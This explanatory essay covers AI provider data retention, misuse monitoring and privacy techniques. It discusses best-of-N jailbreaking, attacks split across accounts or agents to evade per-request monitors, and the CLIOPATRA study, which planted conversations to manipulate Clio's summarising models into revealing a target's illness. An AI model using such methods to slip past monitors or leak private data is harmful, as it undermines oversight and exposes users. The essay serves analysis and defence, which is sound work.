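Some attacks depend on repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Attackers can also divide the work between accounts or agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that saw only one of those tasks might have had no reason to stop it.

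Weak clues add up quickly if the monitor can combine them. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. After k independent clues of this strength, the odds that the user is an attacker are

odds = 3ᵏ / 100,000

One clue gives odds of 3 to 100,000, which would not justify any action. Ten clues raise the odds to about 0.59 to 1, a probability of 37%, and twelve raise the probability to 84%. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests starts again from one in 100,000 every time. A real monitor would gain less from keeping records than these figures suggest, because real clues are rarely independent. For example, a security tester hired to attack a company's systems might ask all twelve questions for good reasons.

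A provider that kept only the running score and deleted the text could still detect patterns it already knows. But when investigators discover a new attack method, they can search for earlier victims only if the old requests still exist.

### A campaign exposed by its own reports

Provider records helped to expose a covert campaign that OpenAI described in October 2026. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented person called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the institute's local staff seem to have done their research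 in good faith, without knowing who employed them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that the operators of a front organisation mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. A filter that searched ChatGPT's answers for propaganda would have missed much of the activity. The internal reports described the organisation and what its operators said they had achieved. They also gave information about campaigns that, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), had not previously been attributed to Russia.

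This is OpenAI's account, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs. It also concerns a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, tool names and times alone probably would not have been enough to reconstruct the campaign. The operators revealed it by describing their secret work to ChatGPT because they wanted help writing it up.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides evidence about agents from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one operation, extortionists stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use an AI model under a customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. This traffic could have looked like a legitimate customer's to a monitor that checked one request at a time.

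### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic introduced a requirement to store all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform that offered them (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

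The rule removed exceptions that businesses had negotiated. Previously, an organisation could have zero data retention in its developer workspaces, in the coding agent Claude Code, or when it used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. To use the new models, it had to turn storage on, but it could keep zero retention for older ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned clients that using the new models voided a zero-retention agreement for that traffic. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

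Anthropic argued that it had to analyse many requests together to detect repeated jailbreak attempts, state espionage and extortion campaigns. It later added that thieves had misused business customers' credentials, and that it could hardly detect such misuse without monitoring traffic over time. It promised not to train models on the stored data and to record each time an employee opened it.

Anthropic changed the wording of these protections over the summer. In June it told customers that its employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. The later version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, blocks staff access by default but gives a flag for "potential harm" as only one example of when a reviewer may look. The exception to deletion also became broader. It first covered data in a safety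 investigation or under a legal duty, but the later version exempts anything the automated systems have flagged.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

Many of the objections came from banks, healthcare providers and law firms. Some of these customers must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and those rules would exclude an Anthropic reviewer. Others would have had to tell their clients that another company would hold their data, and then rewrite contracts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that some firms saw a conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. She adds that an agent working across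 a company's systems may expose far more than a chatbot that handles one transcript.

OpenAI used the dispute to set itself apart, announcing on 19 August that it would continue to offer zero data retention. It criticised recent releases that had forced customers to let their provider store sensitive content. But it agreed with Anthropic that some risks appear only across several interactions. Its alternative was Private Safety Processing, an automated monitor that examines stored content without letting OpenAI's staff read it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

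On 1 September Anthropic changed course and announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitored data in the customer's own cloud storage. The system was in public beta by 25 November.

The 30-day rule is still in force. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it by default to six models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Mythos and Fable. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until they move to the new system. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, and its real-time checks still apply. Businesses that don't qualify must accept at least 30 days of storage or use another model.

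Almost none of this helps Calder, because neither company offers zero retention on its consumer plans. Consumers, who have the least power to negotiate, therefore have the weakest protection, though their agents may handle equally sensitive matters.

Zero data retention may not cover an agent's work, even for business customers. OpenAI excludes its agents endpoint, the address where developers' software sends agent tasks, from zero retention. It keeps the endpoint's monitoring logs for up to 30 days and the agent's saved state until someone deletes it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers have flagged. Willing advises buyers to ask whether a provider's promise covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts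 and responses.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Attackers are rare, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a service has 10 million users and 100 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of flagged users who are malicious is

share = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of users who are malicious, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent users it wrongly flags. Here π = 0.00001, s = 0.99 and f = 0.001, which gives just under 1%.

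| Group | Malicious users | Innocent users | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Left after a second automated check | 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

Reviewing the 10,099 flagged users for 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The reviewer would spend nearly all of that time reading about the private affairs of people who had done nothing wrong.

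The last row assumes a second automated check that keeps 95% of the malicious users and only 1% of the innocent ones. Reviewers would then have 194 cases, about 49 hours of work, and almost half of the cases would involve malicious users. The second check would also miss five more malicious users.

That second check may be hard to build because the innocent people it receives already look suspicious. They include security testers and crime novelists, and the check will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary users. If it passed 10% of them on to human reviewers instead of 1%, about 1,000 innocent users would remain and only 9% of the reviews would concern an offender. To do better, it needs information that the first detector did not use, such as the user's activity over several weeks. Longer storage can therefore protect innocent users from human review, but it also leaves more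 of their data exposed to anyone else who might obtain it.

The example also assumes that the 0.1% is an error rate per user. If it were the rate per request, someone whose agent made 1,000 requests in a month would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. This problem is worse for agents than for chatbots, because a single errand can involve dozens of calls to the model. Even at 0.1% per user, a fresh check every month would wrongly flag about 119,000 people over a year.

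A false flag can extend how long a user's logs are stored, even if nobody reads them. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged interactions for up to two years. In the example, extending storage after any flag would keep the logs of about 10,000 innocent users for longer, compared with about 100 if the extension waited for the second check. Anthropic's own pages leave some doubt about whether a flag alone extends storage, because its list of covered models exempts from deletion only data that is subject to a safety investigation or a legal duty.

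Human review can still be useful at the end of the process. Anthropic says human reviewers confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, although under its new system the reviewers work for the customer. A consumer service has no such customer, so either the provider's staff review the case or the decision is fully automated. A wrongly banned user might well prefer human review.

### Where retention fails

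Attackers can avoid a provider's logs by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CyberScoop reported that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre linked a rise in attacks to people who paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Stored logs can help catch only those using resold access. Keeping logs is therefore most useful for models that can do things open-weight models can't, and it becomes less useful as open-weight models improve.

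The published cases that best demonstrate the value of logs come from models that the new 30-day rule doesn't cover. Anthropic's threat report describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's outputs to train another. Fable 5 only appeared in June, was withdrawn on 12 June and returned on 1 July, so the report covers just a few months of its use. The model's stronger safeguards may also have deterred attackers.

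The announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI also don't say how many attacks were missed by a request-by-request check but revealed by stored logs. Without that count, outsiders can't judge whether keeping logs for 30 days is much better than keeping them for seven, or much worse than keeping them for 90. The stolen API key case would have fitted within a 30-day window. A slower campaign might not, although a provider that flagged one suspicious account early could preserve its records from then on.

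Data stored for safety can also be used for other purposes. Anthropic's promise to use the data only for safety limits what Anthropic does, but a court can still order the company to preserve or disclose it, as one did with OpenAI in the New York Times case. The surveillance company Flock Safety has had similar problems. The Next Web notes that the company cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026, after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

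Automatic deletion limits this danger. If the company deletes safety logs after 30 days, it would have nothing in them to hand over when a demand arrives 40 days after Calder's errands, unless a classifier had flagged her or a court had already ordered the company to keep the data. This protects her only if the company's other copies are deleted too, and many consumer services keep chat history for years for the user's convenience.

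### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works after release. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use these systems in their work.

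These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now begin in 2028. The Commission had proposed 2 August of that year, according to AI Tech Connect.

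The Commission also wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and the Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates, so companies at least know how long they have to prepare.

Calder's agent probably falls outside these duties, because ordering groceries and booking trains are not high-risk uses under the Act. An agent that her employer used to rank job applicants would probably fall within them. Even then, Article 12 requires logs of events that matter for risk and oversight, not a copy of every screenshot or email, so a company could not justify keeping all of them by citing the Act alone.

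The six-month legal minimum is about six times as long as the usual retention period for safety monitoring. A company that keeps logs for both purposes should store event records separately from prompts and tool results. Otherwise, it could end up keeping everything for the six months required only for event records.

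## Collecting less and deleting sooner

Storing event records separately from prompts and tool results is one way to practise data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. Minimisation matters mainly because an application that logs every conversation builds up personal data that employees can misuse and outsiders can steal, as GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks*, a government guide for developers, explains.

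Data minimisation is a legal duty in the EU. Article 5 of the GDPR, as reproduced by the Carter Center, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It also lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for public archives, research and statistics. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* adds that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

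Each company has to work out how many days to keep logs and which fields to record, because Article 5 of the GDPR specifies neither. Ruth Calder lives in the United States and probably has no rights under the GDPR, but companies can turn its rules into a procedure that works anywhere.

### Six steps

1. State the purpose. "Improving the service" is too vague to rule anything out. "Finding out why an errand failed" is specific enough to test each field against.
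2. List the fields that the purpose needs. To investigate a failed errand, these might be the kind of action, whether the user approved it, whether the details matched the request, and whether it succeeded.
3. Drop or coarsen the rest. This includes what the agent asks for in the first place. To find the time of Calder's appointment, it could have requested Thursday morning's events instead of the whole week's.
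4. Restrict access. An engineer repairing the booking tool does not need to read messages, and the company should record who opens the log.
5. Set a deletion date, counted from the day of the action. In the retention settings that Anthropic offers organisations, opening a project restarts its retention period, so a project in regular use might never expire.
6. Verify the deletion. The company can plant an invented record, wait until the deletion date, and then search for it in its live systems and backups. It should ask every business that received a copy to do the same.

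Organisations of all kinds struggle with the last two steps. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which coordinates national regulators, found inconsistent practices and difficulties in setting retention periods and deleting data from backups. Some organisations responded to erasure requests with weak anonymisation instead of deletion. The review involved 32 authorities and 764 organisations, according to *Information and Data Protection Commissioner welcomes publication* (2026) from Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

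The purpose can also change. The Council of Europe warns that when companies improve or retrain a system with records of its use, the original purpose and the retention period become unclear. A company that wants to train a model on its old fault logs has a new purpose and should start again at the first step.

### Calder's day, before and after

Suppose Calder's provider keeps a log only to find out why errands fail. The agent needs the real drug name and address while it is working. Once an errand is over, the provider could replace the full entry with a reduced one and round the time to the day.

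| Full entry | Reduced entry |
|---|---|
| 07:04: ordered lamotrigine, for collection on Hope Street at 17:45 | Purchase; approved; item and shop matched the request; completed |
| 07:31: read the week's calendar, fourteen events | Calendar look-up; completed |
| 07:36: bought a return ticket to Boston for Thursday | Purchase; approved; date and route matched; completed |
| 10:22: searched email for letters about sick leave, opened 23 messages | Email look-up; completed |
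| 12:14: sent four letters to an employment lawyer | Message; approved; recipient and attachments matched; sent |
| 12:40: ordered groceries for delivery to her home | Purchase; approved; items and address matched; completed |
| 16:55: wrote to her son's school about Thursday | Message; approved; recipient matched; sent |
| 21:48: answered a question about dismissal after a seizure | Question answered |

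The reduced entries don't contain the drug, the lawyer, the school or any hint of a diagnosis. A neighbour who saw the groceries arrive could not use that to find Calder's record, because "purchase, Tuesday" fits everyone whose agent bought something that day. The entries also leave out the numbers of events and messages, since unusual counts can identify people.

The provider should also avoid linking one errand to the next. It could give each errand its own random code and send the code to Calder with the receipt, so that she could quote it in a complaint. A permanent code such as 7F31 would link her errands and could reveal a pattern over time. The reduced log has four kinds of entry (purchases, look-ups, messages and questions), so eight entries in a day can be divided among them in 165 ways. Two such days, if linked, allow 165², or 27,225, combinations, and three allow about 4.5 million.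 Some combinations are much more common than others, but someone with a second record of the same days could probably recognise hers.

This reduction has drawbacks. If the agent misunderstood Calder and sent her letters to the wrong firm, the entry might still record a match, and nobody could check. The provider could keep full entries for a few days, which is long enough for most users to notice a mistake. It would then have to look for misuse within those days and could not search older requests for victims of a newly discovered attack. Calder would also lose her history unless the app saved it on her device.

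### When redaction fails

A simpler method is to keep the whole log and have a program black out anything that looks like a name, an email address or an account number. The study by Xu and colleagues suggests that this can both leave people identifiable and make the log less useful.

The researchers' main test used 240 scripted runs of software that processed invented customers' records. They planted a fault in 210 of the runs. In one, the request was for customer A's 64 records, but the output contained 16 of customer B's. To fix this, an engineer has to know that some of the records belong to the wrong customer, but doesn't need to know who either customer is.

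A repair program read an exported copy of each log and proposed a fix, and the researchers reran the software to see whether the output was correct. Separately, an attack program tried to pick the requested customer out of 32 candidates. The study compared 15 ways of preparing the export, including these:

- Pattern-based redaction replaces text shaped like an email address, phone number or key with a placeholder.
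- Field removal deletes the fields that are known to hold identities.
- Comparison results come from a check made before the export. The recipient learns whether the records belong to the requested customer, but not the customer's identity.
- One-run pseudonyms give a customer the same code throughout one run and a new code in the next.

| Export | Faults repaired (of 210) | Customer uniquely identified (of 240) | Customer directly exposed (of 240) |
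|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted log | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Field removal | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Presidio, a ready-made redaction tool | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Counts and technical settings only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison results | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| One-run pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction prevented the repair program from fixing 70 faults: all 60 that involved another customer's records and 10 of the 30 that involved altered amounts. To fix each one, the program needed to compare two identities, which the redaction had replaced with placeholders.

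The redaction patterns missed some details that identified the customer, such as an encoded email address in a notification or an argument in a tool call. A basic search identified the customer in only 49 of the 240 redacted logs. When the attack program also allowed for unusual spelling and spacing and counted fragments of identifiers, it succeeded in 225. A company that checked its logs with only the basic search would have greatly overestimated how well the redaction worked.

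The figure of 65 for unredacted logs understates the risk, because a customer counts as uniquely identified only if they alone receive the highest score. The unredacted logs exposed the right customer every time, but they often also exposed other customers whose records were in the same workspace, and these tied for first place. Redaction could break the tie by removing the other customers' identifiers while missing one of the right customer's. A person reading an unredacted log could tell which customer was the right one, because the log includes the original request.

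After identifiers were removed, row counts still revealed the customer in 97 runs under all 15 methods. When the researchers deleted seven counters from the export of comparison results, matching by row count failed and the repair program still fixed all 210 faults. They tested this only on comparison results, so deleting counters from other exports might prevent some repairs.

One-run pseudonyms can help more with repairs than comparison results do, but they can also make it easier to recognise that two logs concern the same customer and data. In a separate test, a second, independently written repair program fixed all 42 faults with one-run pseudonyms, 39 with comparison results and 28 with either kind of redaction. An attack that linked logs scored 0.96 with one-run pseudonyms and 0.66 with comparison results in one of the three workflows, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.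 The scores were equal in the other two. Pseudonyms that stayed the same from run to run allowed perfect linking in all three.

The scripted runs only approximate an agent, so the researchers also had a small language model carry out 144 tasks by following written instructions. The attack identified the customer in 113 of these runs after pattern-based redaction and in 137 after field removal. The model's own output caused some of this exposure. When the attack could search only the step numbers, explanations, tool names, arguments and responses, it still identified the customer in 127 runs after field removal. An agent tends to repeat personal details as it works, so deleting them from the original record is not enough.

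The zeros in the table mean only that this attack found nothing. It searched for a fixed set of identifier forms, the same set the researchers had written the pseudonym software to cover. They did not test an attacker who reasons from context, as the agents that identified people from AOL search histories did. In Calder's full log, a redaction program would probably remove her email address but leave the drug, the pharmacy's street and her son's school. Comparison results avoid this problem only if the provider deletes the text they came from.

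### Removing details before the provider sees them

Users can also withhold details from the provider. PromptPET, the tool built by Yang and Iqbal with two colleagues, runs on the user's computer and alters a prompt before sending it. Their example is a 35-year-old in Mountain View, recently diagnosed with depression, who asks for a therapist nearby. The tool can redact the age, generalise "depression" to "health", or replace Mountain View with Palo Alto. It can also add noise by sending a decoy request for a dentist alongside the unaltered request for a therapist, then removing the dentists from the answer.

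The researchers tested each technique on 2,182 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, all of which contained personal information. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stood in for the provider and tried to sort each user into advertising categories. Privacy and usefulness scores range from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how many prompts scored well on both, with 0.5 as the cutoff.

| Method | Privacy | Usefulness | Prompts that did well on both |
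|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Redact | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Replace | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| Generalise | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Noise | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |
| PromptPET, which chooses among the four | 0.78 | 0.75 | 73.8% |

At this strength, PromptPET was hardly better than noise alone, the method it selected for 84.8% of the details. In 17.5% of prompts, it altered about three details but failed to protect privacy because the rest of the text still exposed the user. In 7.6%, the answer was no longer useful, and in 1.1% both problems occurred. The tool also added a median of 11.6 seconds to a response that normally took 4.7 seconds.

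Adding decoy requests may spoil an advertising profile, but it is much less helpful against someone who reads the log. A detective or a thief would see both the real request and the decoy, and could look for other evidence of which was real.

Over time, the decoys would become easier to spot. Yang and Iqbal assume that the provider does not compare prompts from different days. Suppose Calder sends five prompts related to epilepsy, and each gets a decoy drawn at random from the 656 types of information in the study's list. The chance that any two of the five decoys match is about 1.5%, so a topic that recurs is almost certainly the real one.

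PromptPET's tests also used single chatbot prompts, not agents. A chatbot can answer a decoy question harmlessly, but an agent given a decoy errand might carry it out. Redaction doesn't work when the errand depends on the redacted detail, such as which drug the pharmacy has to prepare. And a tool that alters only what the user types doesn't protect the emails and calendar entries that the agent collects later.

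Leaving out incidental details takes less away from the answers. When the researchers redacted the third of the details least relevant to the request, the answers lost about 9% of their content, compared with 34% for the most relevant third. Calder could have asked for a train that reached Boston by 9:30 on Thursday without mentioning an appointment. The agent would then have had no reason to open her calendar for that errand.

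### What deletion settings do

Once the provider has the data, the user depends on the provider's deletion rules. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats, even if archived, stay in the account until the user or a workplace policy deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A temporary chat does not enter the history unless the user saves it, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

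Deleting a chat doesn't delete everything connected with it. If Calder had saved one of her sick-leave letters to ChatGPT's file library, she would have to delete that copy separately. A separate control clears the cloud browser's cookies and signed-in sessions. OpenAI's help page on the browser gives no separate retention period for screenshots. When business customers delete files from the library, OpenAI may keep backup copies for up to 30 more days.

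Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also says Anthropic will delete data within 30 days of a user's request. But if the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified data for up to five years. It can keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A score could therefore remain after Anthropic has deleted the chat needed to check it.

Business developers get a better default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company automatically deletes, within 30 days, most of the data they send, so nobody has to remember to delete it.

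Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets automatic deletion at 18 months, which users can change to three months, 36 months or never. With the "Keep Activity" setting off, Google stores chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

Sending feedback can extend retention beyond the shorter period. Even with Keep Activity off, a user who rates an answer sends Google up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including data from connected apps, and Google may keep this for up to three years. If Calder's agent had been Gemini and she had rated its answer at 21:48, the feedback could have included all eight of the day's errands. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

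The exemptions for de-identified data are probably the most important for agent users. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, but that step alone would leave Calder's address and her son's school in the text. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. The protection this gives depends on how thoroughly the companies remove identifying details from the text, and the tests of redaction are not encouraging. The EDPB has criticised other organisations for using poor anonymisation as a substitute for deletion.

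### What a shorter period achieves

Suppose each of Calder's eight errands takes 25 actions, so her agent logs 200 actions a day. The table shows how many logged actions would accumulate if a company applied each retention period to all of them.

| Retention period | Where it applies today | Actions stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | – | 200 |
| 72 hours | Google, with Keep Activity off | 600 |
| 30 days | Anthropic, for most business developers' data | 6,000 |
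| 18 months | Google's default | about 110,000 |
| 2 years | Anthropic's maximum for flagged chats | 146,000 |

Keeping logs for less time greatly reduces how much of someone's past can be seized or stolen. A 30-day log holds about 4% as many actions as a two-year log, so investigators who wanted to know what Calder did on a random day in the past two years would have about a 4% chance of finding it in the 30-day log.

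Deleting logs sooner also leaves less material for recognising people by their habits. The grocery customers whom Tournier and de Montjoye identified placed about one order every two weeks, so a 30-day log would contain only about two orders from each customer.

But the data that remains is not anonymous. Four points were enough to single out most people in location data, and one day of the full log contains far more. Many of the 200 actions are steps in the same errand and reveal little separately, so counting errands is fairer. Calder's eight errands still form 70 groups of four, and some of those groups would probably match nobody else.

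Some products record far more than 200 actions a day. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* describes Computer History, a ChatGPT feature that logs what people do on their own computers. In tests by forensic researchers, two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce about 14,000 events, more than twice the number of actions in Calder's 30-day log.

The raw events stay on the computer for up to 48 hours, but the app also has an AI model summarise them. It saves the summaries as plain text files that any app on the computer can open. A company that advertises a short retention period for raw data should therefore also set one for summaries, memories and anything else it derives from that data.

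### How a legal hold overrides deletion

Every provider that promises to delete data makes an exception for legal duties. A legal hold does not change what the user sees, so someone who deleted a chat while OpenAI was under the preservation order in the New York Times lawsuit could not have told from the app that the company still had it. OpenAI announced that order publicly, but a provider may have to keep a demand about a single user secret.

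A legal hold can apply to data that the user has already deleted. Suppose Calder deletes Tuesday's conversation on Wednesday, and her provider takes the full 30 days to remove it. If a hold covering her data arrives 20 days after she deletes the conversation, the provider has to preserve the whole log, including the mentions of the drug, the lawyer and the school.

When a hold also covers future data, a short deletion period has no effect while the order lasts. Even if Calder deleted every conversation on the day it ended, the provider would still accumulate records of 200 actions a day, or 36,500 in six months.

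Minimising the log still helps in that case. If the provider reduced its entries as in the table of Calder's day, the order would normally preserve "message; approved; recipient matched; sent" and not the letters to her lawyer. However, the order would also cover the full entries that the provider keeps for a few days to correct mistakes, and the provider might have to keep new entries in full. Only details it never stored, such as the thirteen calendar events the agent had no need to read, would be unavailable.

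## Publishing usage statistics without exposing users

A provider that deletes Ruth Calder's log may still keep statistics that include her, such as the number of users whose agents ordered medicine that month. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that developers want such statistics to learn what people commonly use a tool for and where it fails.

Statistics about a group can expose its members. If a report stated that all four people who used the agent at a small firm had asked about sick leave, their manager would learn that each of them had asked. Under draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026), aggregate data may count as personal data if someone could use a known technique to extract information about an individual from it.

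Anthropic mainly relies on language models to leave out personal details. Google has developed a method that adds random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one conversation.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

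1. Extract attributes. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. Group similar conversations. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings are close together, and then divides them into clusters.
3. Drop small groups. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
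4. Summarise. A larger model reads a sample of the answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. Audit. Another prompt asks a model to rate each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

If Calder's late-night question went through Clio, the first model might reduce it to "asks about employment rights after a medical event". Clio might then put it in a cluster called "Explain employees' rights during illness". An analyst would see the cluster's title, its description and the number of conversations in it.

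Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. To check its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

### The original privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues also used 5,000 real conversations to measure how much private information remained after each stage. A language model scored the text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could not). A score of 3 was acceptable and meant that the text might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

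About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first model summarised them, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

These results depend on how well the scoring model detects private information. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, it distinguished private descriptions from safe ones 98% of the time. However, the researchers made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into safe descriptions. These details are probably easier for a model to detect than an unusual combination of ordinary facts.

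A summary that quotes users is much riskier. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted identifying strings, such as invented email addresses, in many of them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked planted strings from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances leaked, about 3%, because each summary quoted few conversations.

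Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and redacted text that matched known patterns. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The redaction patterns covered the kinds of string Mehta had planted, so the result provides little evidence that the safeguards would protect details nobody anticipated. Mehta did not test the two safeguards separately.

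Clio's summaries aren't supposed to quote anyone, so 50 out of 52 is not an estimate of how much Clio leaks. But the model that writes them could include a personal detail by mistake, or because someone manipulated it.

### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an outsider could manipulate Clio into revealing what illness a particular person had discussed. The hypothetical attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker submits conversations designed to end up in the same cluster as the target's and to influence how the models summarise that cluster. If the attack works, the published description of the cluster reveals the illness.

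The researchers attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. They used 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 100 synthetic medical conversations as targets, one at a time. The attacker could decline to answer when no description matched the target. The last column of the table shows how often a language model correctly guessed the same people's illnesses without seeing Clio's descriptions.

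| Models used in the copy | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness | Correct when named | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The 65% figure is the attacker's best case. It comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude models, the attacker named an illness for only 17% of targets but was right every time.

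The attack also became less effective as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy used Claude models, the attack exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A real study may use more conversations than that, but exposing even 2% of targets would be a serious leak from a system that is supposed to reveal nothing private.

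Clio's audit step did not help. In the five-symptom test, the attacker extracted an illness from 163 descriptions across the four model families. The auditing model approved all of them and gave more than half the highest score. Its reasons included that the descriptions had no names or locations and that many people share an age and gender. This would be reasonable if readers knew nothing else about the target, but the attacker already had auxiliary information.

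In a smaller test, the researchers recovered invented API keys from 56 of 100 synthetic requests to write an app. Those requests required the key to appear unchanged, which probably made leaks more likely. The result is still relevant to coding agents because people give them real credentials.

### Anthropic's audit and the reply

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had let three outside groups study Claude's users through Anthropic Insights. The groups were from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's staff checked the cluster descriptions and counts by hand before giving them to the researchers, and Anthropic later published this data.

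Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy audit of the data by a team at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the offer of more. It also received Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the attackers and harms the system should withstand.

The team did not re-identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster so that only extremely popular tools could be recognized this way.

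The threat model borrows three criteria for anonymous data from the EDPB's guidelines, which the board adopted for public consultation on 7 July, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026):

- No record isolation: no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
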